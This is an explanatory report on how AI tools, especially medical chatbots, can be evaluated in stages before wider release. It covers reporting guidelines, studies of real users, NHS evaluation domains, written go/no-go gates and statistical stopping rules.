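The guideline makes a comparison group optional. Small studies rarely include enough patients and doctors to establish a benefit, and researchers can often estimate the likely size of the effect from existing records. The guideline also allows changes to the system during the study if researchers report when and why they made each change and what happened afterwards. The experts disagreed about allowing changes, even though adapting the system is a large part of the purpose of an early pilot.

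DECIDE-AI has no item on how much users trust the system, although the tools it covers work only by influencing people. Vasey and colleagues consider trust essential for planning training and later trials, but they left it out because there is no accepted way to measure it.

DECIDE-AI also specifies what researchers should report, but not how good the results must be. A careless study can satisfy every item if its flaws are fully reported. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence as a sign of quality, but *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), a review of six studies, used the guideline to assess study quality.

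### A closer model in surgery

DECIDE-AI drew on a framework from surgery called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study). Introducing an AI tool resembles introducing a new operation more closely than introducing a fixed pill. A surgeon who invents an operation changes it after the first few patients and gets better at it with practice. Other surgeons then have to learn it, and some do it badly. Under IDEAL, a few surgeons refine the operation during Development, more of them try it during Exploration, and the large comparison comes only in Assessment.

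*From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework for AI in radiology and brain surgery. Its version, IDEAL-AI, sets no fixed number of patients for each stage. US drug regulations can describe Phase I as involving 20 to 80 people because each person who takes the drug adds evidence about what it does in humans. An algorithm may have learned from millions of old records before any doctor has used it on a patient, so the number of records does not show how much it has been used in live care. Fifty thousand scans from one machine also provide very little evidence of how the algorithm will perform on another manufacturer's machine.

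Saini and colleagues would judge how far a tool has progressed by its intended use and risk, the variety of hospitals and scanners, the precision of the results, and whether the testing was retrospective, silent or live. This seems right, although a hospital committee would find these criteria harder to apply than a threshold count of 80.

They illustrate the stages with a program that outlines brain tumours for surgeons:

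- **Idea:** researchers define the program's use and decide in advance which errors in the outline would be unacceptable.
- **Development:** they test it on stored scans, freeze the model and, where feasible, run a silent trial.
- **Exploration:** surgeons use it under supervision at a growing range of hospitals, while researchers record how often they correct or override it.
- **Assessment:** a trial at several sites compares planning with and without the program, using outcomes such as how much tumour surgeons remove and whether patients suffer new neurological damage.
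- **Long-term study:** hospitals watch for rare errors and declining performance, and send each major update back to an earlier stage.

The plan requires "clinically meaningful benefit" at the Assessment stage but does not specify how much benefit is enough, so each team would have to set that threshold for its own tool.

### When the product has no single use

Unlike a tumour-outlining program, which does one job, a general-purpose language model might explain a diagnosis or summarise a hospital record, and its developer can't run a trial for every possible use. The three-phase lifecycle of Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore begins by testing the base model, before anyone has built a particular product on it. They cite Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 model as an example of this first phase. The report covers tests of consumer health questions, high-risk situations and the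 model's ability to ask for missing clinical details. In one such test, a simulated patient withholds some details, and the test checks whether the model asks for them before giving advice.

The second phase tests a specific product, and the third monitors it in use. Throughout, evaluators combine exam-style questions, automated grading by another AI model and review by human experts. Expert review is also imperfect, since two physicians commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more in a rating task. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues reject universal pass marks and want clinical and development teams to set thresholds for each product according to its risk.

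The lifecycle realistically reflects how companies build these systems, but it omits the most valuable part of the drug model, a separate phase that compares people who have the product with people who don't. It includes pilots and staged rollouts, but monitoring health outcomes is only a long-term goal. A company could therefore complete all three phases and still not know whether its product improves anyone's health.

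### An attempt in cybersecurity

In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States proposed similar phases for AI tools that defend computer networks. They took vaccine trials as their model. Experts would first examine a tool's design, and testers would then try it against malicious software in a controlled environment. A larger test under realistic conditions would follow, and then monitored deployment, with the possibility of a recall.

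The laboratory had been testing products for the US Navy, and its researchers noticed only afterwards that their process resembled a vaccine trial. They had interviewed a few dozen companies about their technology and found that salesmanship made the discussions less clear. They had also designed large experiments, including one that tested antivirus products on 100,000 files and another that ran hundreds of simulated attack campaigns against a test network.

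The researchers had not yet carried out the next step, a pilot on real networks. They proposed using *honeypots*, realistic computers with no defences, as a kind of placebo. They would place these beside protected machines and compare how each group fared. Unlike a virus, however, a human attacker may well compare the machines and choose the easier target, which would make the tool look more effective than it would be if every machine had it. Attackers can also study a defence and find ways around it, so a good trial result may not last.

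Recalls are also difficult, because customers may be tied to a contract or reluctant to write off what they have spent. Begoli and colleagues say the medical model inspired their scheme, but they don't strongly claim that it fits cybersecurity exactly. Their caution is appropriate, because the part of the scheme most like a clinical trial was still being planned.

### Procedures and labels

The same phase number can mean different things in different schemes. In Park and colleagues' scheme, a phase 1 AI tool may have been tested only on stored data and invented cases. Vasey and colleagues liken phases 1 and 2 of a drug trial to early live use, when patients are already at risk. They note that the field has no agreed names or definitions for its stages. A hospital therefore learns little from a company's announcement of a "phase 2" AI tool unless the company also says who used the tool and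 whether their decisions affected patients.

Staged testing of medical software predates the drug analogy. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* reproduces an eight-stage plan that Shortliffe and Davis published in 1975. The plan moved from formal tests of performance to a trial in a realistic setting, then to follow-up studies and release. This sequence makes sense without the comparison to drugs, though the comparison helps doctors recognise the idea and gives it some prestige.

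The silent trial and the randomised comparison are working procedures, because researchers can carry them out and a tool can fail them. DECIDE-AI is a working procedure for reporting. But the drug model's compulsory order is mostly missing, and an AI device can reach the US market without anything like a Phase III trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and just 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials. The study relied on public databases, so it would have missed companies' unpublished work, though such work is of little help to a hospital deciding what to buy.

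Language models show a similar pattern. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* (2026) cites a count of 1,048 real-world studies of clinical language models published between January 2022 and September 2025, alongside several thousand that used simulations or exam questions. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

It is harder to say whether following a whole framework improves patients' outcomes. Park and colleagues argue from the analogy with drugs and devices, and Saini and colleagues offer an illustrative plan, but neither paper compares hospitals that followed the phases with hospitals that didn't. In *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*, van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies proposing frameworks and produced their own five-stage framework, which they say still needs validation on real deployments.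 Pooling the existing research would not settle the question because, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes, studies of AI tools after development differ widely in design.

The evidence for individual steps is better. The Toronto silent trial revealed a failure that the laboratory test had missed, and a randomised trial can show whether one tool helps the patients enrolled. To test a whole framework, researchers would have to compare many hospitals introducing similar tools, some with the full sequence and some without, and count the harm from delay as well as from faulty advice.

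## What is measured at each stage

In a staged plan, evaluators first measure what the system produces, then what people do with it, and later what happens to clinics, schools or public services once many people rely on it. They measure more than the system's output because a program can be more accurate than a doctor and still leave her with fewer correct diagnoses, as in the invented example of the 100 cases.

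### Output, use and wider effects

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind described these kinds of measurement as three layers of one evaluation. They drew on system safety engineering, whose practitioners doubt that checking each component separately can show that a complex system is safe, because accidents often come from how components and people interact.

Misinformation illustrates how the measurements differ between layers. At the *capability* layer, evaluators measure how often a model produces false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, they measure whether people believe those statements, which depends on the audience and on how the product presents them. One experiment found that people believed synthetic misinformation more readily as video than as text. At the *systemic impact* layer, evaluators study whether the falsehoods spread and damage trust in the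 media, which depends partly on things no developer controls, such as whether a country has fact-checkers.

The layers of evaluation can rank two systems differently. Suppose chatbot A gives wrong advice in 4% of conversations, but its clumsy hedging helps users spot three-quarters of the errors. Chatbot B gives wrong advice in only 2%, but it writes so smoothly that users spot one error in ten. B is more accurate, yet it misleads users in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 1% for A.

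Each layer needs its own methods. For capability, evaluators can use standard test sets, human raters, and testers who deliberately try to provoke failures. The second layer always requires human participants, in experiments or in studies of ordinary use. For the third, Weidinger and colleagues list impact assessments, forecasts, simulations, and staged release itself. Evaluators could compare emergency queues in regions that get the symptom chatbot at different times, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

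In 2025 Weidinger and colleagues, by then from several companies and universities, kept the layers and put more weight on revising the measures. Developers might learn from monitoring that a model writes working code that users misunderstand and misapply. They can then add a readability test and run it before the next release. The list of criteria can grow in the same way. Work on car safety first focused on driver error, then on how well the car protects its occupants in a crash, and European rules later covered pedestrians and cyclists too. For the symptom chatbot, a nurse might notice in stage 2 that patients read "see a doctor soon" as "some time this month". The company could then check, before anyone uses the next version, that every such answer gives a time limit.

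### Three models that passed alone and failed with users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on the same medical scenarios, both alone and with ordinary people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario.

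The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to each model 600 times.

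| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | Significantly more often than people with a model | About as often as people with a model |

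The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions. Using a model did not measurably help people decide where to go for care.

Part of the loss came from what users typed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with over 90% when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later.

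People also left out correct answers that the models had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. The conditions in people's final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7% correct.

The models also made errors of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended the Australian emergency number.

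Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The first gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually beat the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a condition while people using it scored below 20% on the same condition. In the second test, another language model played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants. Their choices were also far too uniform, with all ten simulated patients right or all ten wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

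A company that relied on exam scores would therefore have approved all three models, but Bean and colleagues concluded that none was ready for direct patient care.

The drop from about 95% to about 34% probably exaggerates the problem a little. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The drop in choosing the right level of care, which matters more for a patient's safety, was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. Participants were also reading about an illness rather than experiencing it, and someone with a real headache may describe it better, or may panic. The models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using those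 models would do better.

### Testing the assumptions one by one

Anyone who takes a benchmark score as a forecast of real performance is assuming several things about the users. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (May 2026) proposes writing these assumptions down and testing each in turn. If R_B is the score on the benchmark and R_D the score in real use, the loss is roughly the sum of what each failed assumption costs:

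R_B − R_D ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

In Bean and colleagues' data on naming medical conditions, the model scores 95% when it is given doctors' full descriptions. The score falls 12 points, to 83%, when patients' own messages replace those descriptions. It falls another 19 points, to 64%, when the model has a whole conversation with the patient instead of answering a single message. It falls a further 30 points when the patient rather than the model gives the final answer.

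The first two are *task assumptions*, which evaluators can check from conversations alone. The last is an *outcome assumption*, which they can check only by finding out what people do or what happens to them. For example, evaluators can't learn from a benchmark whether patients take the advice, even if its conversations are realistic.

The proposed protocol has five steps:

1. The organisation that wants to use the model compares the benchmark with its own plans. A *BenchmarkCard*, filled in by the benchmark's designers, helps with this. It states who wrote the examples, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and which outcome the benchmark scores.
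2. The organisation collects a small sample of real messages and conversations.
3. It measures how far performance drops on them, and improves the model where the drop is large.
4. Once the remaining drop is acceptable, experts rank the outcome assumptions by how much damage they could do and how little evidence supports them.
5. The organisation tests the most important ones in behavioural studies or randomised trials. If one fails, it changes the model, the measure or the way people use the system.

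For the symptom chatbot, the company might find in step 5 that people told to book an urgent appointment often forget. It could add a reminder and then test whether more of them book.

Outcome assumptions also include the use of a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for the result that matters. The paper cites a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers used a language model while assessing patients for conditions such as malaria. The model's advice led them to rethink their diagnoses, and they preferred the notes written with its help, so a satisfaction survey would have made the tool look like a success. But the tool did not make them better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

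The protocol is sensible, but the exact figures deserve less trust. They come from one study, and the split between the first two losses depends on the order of the calculation. The 30 points are the remainder, so they also contain any other difference, including the advantage of listing more conditions. Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions.

The claim that better benchmarks could deal with the first 31 points also looks optimistic. A stored conversation can't react when a new model asks a different question. Simulated patients can, but they were poor predictors of real patients. Measuring some of the 19 points lost in conversation will probably require real people too.

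### Eight areas in the health service

From 2020 to 2024, a British government programme spent more than £100 million on AI for the NHS. Independent teams evaluated 13 of the products in real use at several sites each. According to NHS England, they examined each product in eight areas, or *domains*:

- **Safety:** what could go wrong, and who manages the risk?
- **Accuracy:** how often is the product right in real conditions?
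- **Effectiveness:** does it improve patients' health, their experience or the running of the service?
- **Value:** what does it cost, and is the result worth the money?
- **Fit with sites:** does it meet a need there, and do staff and patients accept it?
- **Implementation:** why did the site adopt it, and what got in the way?
- **Feasibility of scaling up:** could other sites, with other computers and habits, use it too?
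- **Sustainability:** can the sites keep it going, with a fair price and continued training of the model?

Only the first two domains are mainly about the product, and even those depend on where people use it. Evaluators looked at all eight domains during the same stage, so the domains broaden the range of questions but don't set an order for asking them.

The less technical domains mattered in one study, which planned to compare four sites using an AI tool for chest images with four sites without it. Only two sites signed up to use the tool, they sent fewer images than expected, and their clinicians weren't using the results to treat patients. The team had to use old images instead and survey 60 clinicians about what they would do with the tool. A test of accuracy would not have revealed the low use. Counting how often people use a system takes little effort, and evaluators should probably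 do it before they measure anything else about its benefits.

Interviews also helped in evaluating a stroke-care platform that used AI to analyse brain scans and let specialists view the scans remotely. If patients got treatment sooner, remote viewing alone might have been the reason. The evaluators could begin to separate the two effects by asking clinicians which parts they used and why.

The plans also had a large gap on differences between groups of patients. Only two of the 13 evaluations had a separate question about these, though every team had instructions to consider them. By comparison, all 13 had a question about whether the product made economic sense, and seven had one directly about its effect on patients' outcomes. NHS England suggests that future programmes make health inequalities a separate domain, which seems right, since teams with eight other headings to fill will easily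 neglect a topic without its own heading.

### Starting from what people worry about

A fixed list of domains can omit whatever matters most at a particular site. CIRCLE, the framework by Schwartz and colleagues, starts by asking the people affected what matters to them. Its six stages are *Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn* and *Extend*. These are steps in an evaluation and don't specify how many people have access to the system.

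Schwartz and colleagues give the example of a school considering a chatbot. In Contextualize, teachers and parents describe their hopes and fears, and the evaluators turn these into a named concern, such as teachers relying too much on the chatbot. In Identify, the evaluators make the concern specific enough to observe, for instance as a change in how carefully teachers review material, and plan how to collect the evidence. In Represent, they run the trial with teachers of varied experience and some people who don't use AI, because the chatbot may affect those people too.

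In the Compare stage, evaluators analyse the results. For example, they might count how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what the pupils are supposed to learn, and compare this with the pupils' marks and the chatbot's transcripts. In the Learn stage, they discuss the findings with the people who raised the concern. In the Extend stage, they continue monitoring and may return to the first stage if they find a new concern.

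The school is only an illustration, and Schwartz and colleagues report no completed evaluation that would show whether the method works. But the method could identify effects to measure that no exam question would suggest. For example, a clinic receptionist might predict that patients will arrive insisting on the diagnosis the symptom chatbot gave them, and that doctors will spend half of each appointment arguing about it.

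### Measures for the symptom chatbot

The table applies these ideas to the five stages of the symptom chatbot and to the tests before anyone uses it. The measures draw on Bean and colleagues and the NHS evaluations, but the results that would block the next stage are only illustrations. Clinicians would have to decide how many cases of each are too many. No stage follows stage 5, so for that stage the last column lists reasons to narrow or withdraw the service.

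| Stage | Measure | How the company collects it | Result that would block progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before users | Missed emergencies | Doctors write cases and agree on the right advice | The chatbot recommends home care in a clear emergency |
| Before users | Consistency | Testers describe each case in several different ways | The advice switches between hospital and home care with the wording |
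| 1. Initial user trial | Symptoms that users leave out | A nurse reads the conversation, then interviews the user | Users omit important symptoms and the chatbot fails to ask |
| 1. Initial user trial | Understanding of the advice | Users say in their own words what they would do next | People advised to seek urgent care say they would wait |
| 2. Supervised pilot | Actual use | Logs, and observation at both clinics | Most patients give up halfway, or staff ignore the summaries |
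| 2. Supervised pilot | Delay | Time from an urgent message to a clinician's reply | Urgent patients wait longer than they did on the phone line |
| 2. Supervised pilot | Near misses | Staff reports and a weekly review of conversations | The same kind of near miss returns after a repair |
| 3. Controlled comparison | Right level of care | Doctors judge the records without knowing who had the chatbot | Patients do no better than with the phone line |
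| 3. Controlled comparison | Serious harm | Hospital records for both groups | More late emergency treatment in the chatbot group |
| 3. Controlled comparison | Total cost | Staff time, visits and software, for both groups | The clinic saves money only by sending more people to hospital |
| 4. Monitored wide release | Results by group | Records broken down by age, language and illness | One group does worse than before, even if the average improves |
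| 4. Monitored wide release | Rare harms | Adverse-event reports and searches of hospital records | Several similar serious cases with a plausible link to the advice |
| 4. Monitored wide release | Load on hospitals | Emergency visits in regions with and without the chatbot | Visits rise but doctors find no more serious illness |
| 5. Long-term use | Habits of seeking care | Surveys of the same users over years | More users delay calling a doctor about warning signs |
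| 5. Long-term use | Ability to do without it | Yearly counts of nurses and phone lines | Clinics could no longer cope if the chatbot stopped |

In stage 1, asking users to explain the advice in their own words is more useful than asking whether it was clear, because someone who has misunderstood "urgent" will still say it was clear. The nurse's interview can similarly reveal symptoms that are missing from the transcript because the user didn't think they were worth typing.

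The "right level of care" measure in stage 3 should count recommending too much care as an error, as well as recommending too little. If the company measured only missed emergencies, a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score.

Stage 4 breaks the results down by group because an average can hide a large loss. For example, the old phone line might have directed 75% of all callers to the right care, while the chatbot directs 80% of fluent English speakers there but only 50% of everyone else. If nine users in ten are fluent, the overall rate is 77%, so the company can truthfully announce an improvement even though the other tenth of its users are much worse off. A trial of several thousand people may include too few non-fluent speakers to reveal the problem.

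### Slower, costlier and harder to score

An engineer can run an automated test overnight. NHS England recommends at least two years for evaluating a product at several sites, because planning and getting approvals, recording how the clinics worked beforehand, and letting staff get used to the product each take several months. Schwartz and colleagues accept that their approach is slower and takes more resources than a benchmark. The delay is awkward for software that changes every few months. Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were available.

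But much of that delay came after the experiment. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and at £2.25 each, the 1,298 participants cost about £2,900. This excludes the time of the researchers and seven doctors, which was surely worth far more. Even so, some automated testing is much more expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. HELM tests far more than ten medical scenarios do, but a company that can afford it can also afford to watch a few hundred people use its chatbot. Measuring health outcomes and wider effects is what takes the most time and money.

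*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* answers the objection about cost by pointing out that a few samples from the real setting are enough to check task assumptions, and that later evaluators can reuse the results if someone keeps a public database. This is convincing for conversations but helps less with patients' outcomes, because detecting a rare harm takes many patients, however carefully the evaluators rank their assumptions. Weidinger and colleagues suggest concentrating on the uses with the highest risk, such as medicine and law, or on the most vulnerable people. A chatbot that recommends stretches would then need very few of the measures in the table.

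Evaluators can also save time with a weaker design. Eleven of the 13 NHS evaluations compared sites before and after they adopted the product, without randomisation, partly so that companies could keep updating their software. More patients had blood clots removed after the stroke tool arrived, but with this design the evaluators could not tell in their interim report whether the tool or a nationwide rise was responsible. They had planned to look at similar hospitals without the tool, which is a good compromise when randomisation isn't possible.

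Scoring is harder to speed up. Everyone can agree on how many exam questions a model answered correctly, but "relying too much on a chatbot" has no obvious unit, so evaluators have to choose something they can observe, such as how often users check the advice elsewhere. Another team might choose differently. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the meaning always gets lost in this step. Their best reply is that narrow tests have the same weakness, and it is just harder to see. For example, one test of harmful stereotypes in language models counted word associations and treated "Norwegian" and "salmon" as a harmful pair, so its score was easy to calculate but meant very little. Weidinger and colleagues recommend measuring the same concern in several ways and examining any disagreement between the results.

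However, as with endpoints in a drug trial, adding measures produces more results that are due only to chance. If each of the 13 measures in the five user stages has an independent one-in-twenty chance of raising a false alarm, a chatbot with no real problems has about a 49% chance of setting off at least one. The company should therefore name in advance the few measures that can block a stage, chiefly those for serious harm and for the main benefit, and treat an alarm on any other measure as a reason to investigate.

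## How to decide that a system may move to the next stage

Suppose the symptom chatbot has finished its supervised pilot with 500 patients at two clinics. Nobody came to serious harm, most patients liked it, and the company has a launch date to meet. Under that pressure, people interpret results generously. If a patient with chest pain waited four hours for a clinician's reply, somebody will blame the delay on short staffing that day, perhaps correctly. The company can guard against this by writing down, before the pilot starts, which results would allow wider use and which would prevent it.

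### The written gate

A written gate needs acceptance criteria, stopping rules, a named decision-maker and a rollback plan. For the step from the pilot to the controlled comparison, it might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | What the company writes before the pilot starts |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Nurses have reached at least 490 of the 500 patients two weeks after use; the chatbot told nobody with an emergency to stay at home; urgent patients waited no longer than on the phone line |
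| Stopping rules | One death or lasting injury that the advice may have caused suspends the pilot the same day, and so does a second missed emergency |
| Decision-maker | The clinics' medical director, or a named deputy; the product manager presents evidence but does not decide |
| Rollback plan | The phone line stays staffed; an engineer can switch the chatbot off within 15 minutes at any hour; nurses ring everyone who used it in the previous three days |

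The stopping rules apply during the pilot and the acceptance criteria apply at its end, so a result can fail the acceptance criteria without stopping the pilot. For example, a single missed emergency would not suspend this pilot, but the company would have to repair the fault and test again before the chatbot could move to the next stage.

The criterion about reaching patients may be the most important one in the table. A patient who doesn't answer the phone may be on holiday or in intensive care. If nurses lose touch with 50 of the 500 patients, a finding of "no serious harm" covers only the other 450.

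Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance, and decision rules that tie each test result to an action, such as blocking the release or starting an incident response. Without such rules, Zhou warns, even well-designed tests may fail to influence practice. Zhou also wants people other than the developers to challenge the evidence. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* adds that a successful silent trial does not by itself justify live use. Both papers are proposals, so they offer more argument than evidence that written rules for moving to the next stage prevent harm.

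The company should be able to change a criterion that turns out to be silly, but it should record the change and the reason before anyone sees more results. Otherwise the criteria will drift towards whatever the chatbot achieves.

### What a clean record rules out

The medical director now has 500 uses without a serious event. How dangerous could the chatbot still be?

Let p be the probability that one use causes serious harm, and assume that the uses are independent. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

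(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a system causes no serious harm in n uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of serious harm is about 3/n. After 300 clean uses, the rate may still be 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean uses. If serious harm occurs once, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and if it occurs twice, to about 6.3.

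For the pilot, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If 2,000 people receive the chatbot in the next stage, up to 12 of them could be seriously harmed, and that would still be consistent with the pilot's results. The medical director should see that number on the first page of the report, because "no serious events" sounds more reassuring than it is.

A company can also use the rule to judge how fast it can safely grow. After n clean uses, a next stage ten times as large could cause up to 10n × 3/n = 30 serious events, while one twice as large could cause up to six. A company that multiplies its users by ten at every stage therefore always faces up to 30 possible serious events in the next one, however long its clean record.

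The bound assumes that uses are independent. If 30 patients with the same illness each use the chatbot ten times without a failure, the company learns little more from those 300 uses than it would from 30, so the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

### How much harm the stages prevent

Suppose the chatbot seriously harms 0.2% of its users, and nobody knows this. The company admits 100 new users, then 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000. It stops for good after any stage in which three or more users are seriously harmed. If all 111,100 people started at once, the chatbot would seriously harm about 222 of them.

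| Stage | New users | Chance that the stage takes place | People harmed if it does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 68% | 20 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 100,000 | About 1 in 3 million | 200 | Almost 0 |
| Total | | | | About 16 |

The chances come from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of rare events when the average is known. In stage 2 the average is two events, so the probability that the company sees two or fewer and goes on is e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2), or about 68%. In stage 3 the average is 20, so the company is practically certain to see more than two and stop.

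Staging reduces the expected number of people harmed from about 222 to about 16. Most of those 16 are harmed in stage 3, where the company waits until all 10,000 people have used the chatbot before it counts the events. If it stopped as soon as the third event in a stage occurred, the expected number would fall to about four. This change takes very little extra effort when somebody can learn of each event straight away, which it requires.

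The limit of three events is less sensible in a large stage. Suppose the company considers a rate of 1 in 10,000 acceptable, given the chatbot's benefits, and the chatbot has exactly that rate. Stage 4 would then produce ten events on average, and the rule would stop an acceptable system more than 99% of the time. The limit should therefore depend on the size of the stage.

Suppose that each stage lasts a month and the harm takes six months to appear. The first three stages will show no harm, and all 111,100 people will have used the chatbot by the time the first case appears. If the damage is already done by then, the chatbot will harm about 222 of them, as many as if it had launched to everyone immediately. If the damage builds up with continued use, withdrawing the chatbot at the first sign of harm would still spare some people.

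One remedy is to make each stage longer than the likely delay. With fialuridine, the first liver failed in the thirteenth week, so no number of four-week trials would have been enough. But three stages of six months each would delay the chatbot's wide release by a year and a half. The company also has to guess the delay before it has seen the harm. It could base this guess on similar services, though there may be little evidence about slow changes in habits.

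### Checking the data more than once

A company that wants to stop at the third event has to keep checking the data, and each extra check raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the chatbot is exactly as safe as the phone line, and the team raises an alarm whenever it sees a difference so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. If the team checks once, at the end, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. With evenly spaced checks along the way, the risk rises to about 14% for five checks and about 19% for ten.

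The same thing happens when a team hopes for good news. If it checks the chatbot's benefit every Monday and ends the trial the first time the result looks impressive, it will often have picked a lucky week. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes this habit at LinkedIn, where almost everyone assumed that an experiment would reach statistical significance if it ran long enough.

*Sequential tests* correct for checking the data repeatedly. A simple version uses a stricter threshold at every check. With five checks, the team raises an alarm only for a difference that chance would produce about 1.6% of the time, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. Data monitoring committees in drug trials use rules of this kind.

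In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that lets a company check the results after every use of its chatbot. Suppose the company would accept serious harm in 1 use in 2,000 but not in 1 in 500. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A harmful use is four times as likely under the unacceptable rate, so each one multiplies the score by 4. A clean use is slightly less likely under that rate, so each one multiplies the score by about 0.9985. The company suspends the chatbot if the score reaches 20, which happens if the third harmful use comes within about the first 775 uses, the fourth within 1,700 or the fifth within 2,600.

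The limit of 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less, however often the company checks the score. If the chatbot has the acceptable rate, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

The stage can also end favorably, if the score falls to 1/20. With no events, this takes about 2,000 uses. The rule of three needs only 1,500 to rule out a rate of 1 in 500, but it assumes that the results are checked only once, after a number of uses chosen in advance. The score needs about 500 more because it allows stopping at any time.

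For the worst harms, a false alarm is usually a smaller mistake than missing a real problem. If a company suspends a chatbot that turns out to be safe, it loses only the time the chatbot was suspended. It is therefore reasonable to suspend a chatbot after one death that its advice may have caused, as in the sample gate, without waiting for a test to confirm the link.

### How software companies widen a release

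Large software companies decide thousands of times a year whether a new version may move to the next stage. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), by a group mostly from Microsoft, describes how a new version passes through *rings* of users. The first one or two rings contain only employees, followed by outside volunteers and then everyone else. At each ring, engineers read user comments and watch figures such as the crash rate.

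Xia and colleagues are fairly critical of this practice. Nobody has a principled way to choose how long a version stays in a ring. The volunteers are enthusiasts, who differ from ordinary users. Crash rates vary so much with the day of the week and the season that engineers can reliably detect only large changes, of perhaps 10% or more. And the process mostly checks whether the software works, even though most new features don't improve users' experience as their developers hoped.

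Their solution, the *controlled rollout*, is to run a randomised experiment inside every ring. A holiday then affects users of the old and new versions equally, and engineers can often detect differences of less than 1%. A company could do the same with the symptom chatbot from the second stage onwards, although a comparison among volunteers shows only how the chatbot affects volunteers.

LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year when Xu and colleagues studied how its teams widened them. The teams had used more than 300 different sequences of steps in 2015 alone. A typical experiment took four steps of about six days each, and teams waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%. The framework that replaced these habits has four phases:

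1. The feature goes to a small share of users, only to catch serious problems. The team moves on as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for proof of benefit.
2. Half of the users get it for at least a week. This is where the team measures its effect.
3. If engineers are worried about the load on their computers, they raise the share in quick steps of a day or less.
4. If the team wants to learn about lasting effects, it keeps a small group, such as 5%, without the feature for a month or more.

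The second phase uses half of the users because an even split gives the most precise comparison. If a share q of users has the feature, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This factor is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, so the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide at 5%.

Keeping a release small can do more damage than expanding it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a feature reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks gives too little data to detect the loss, while testing it on 50% for two days gives enough and loses less revenue in total.

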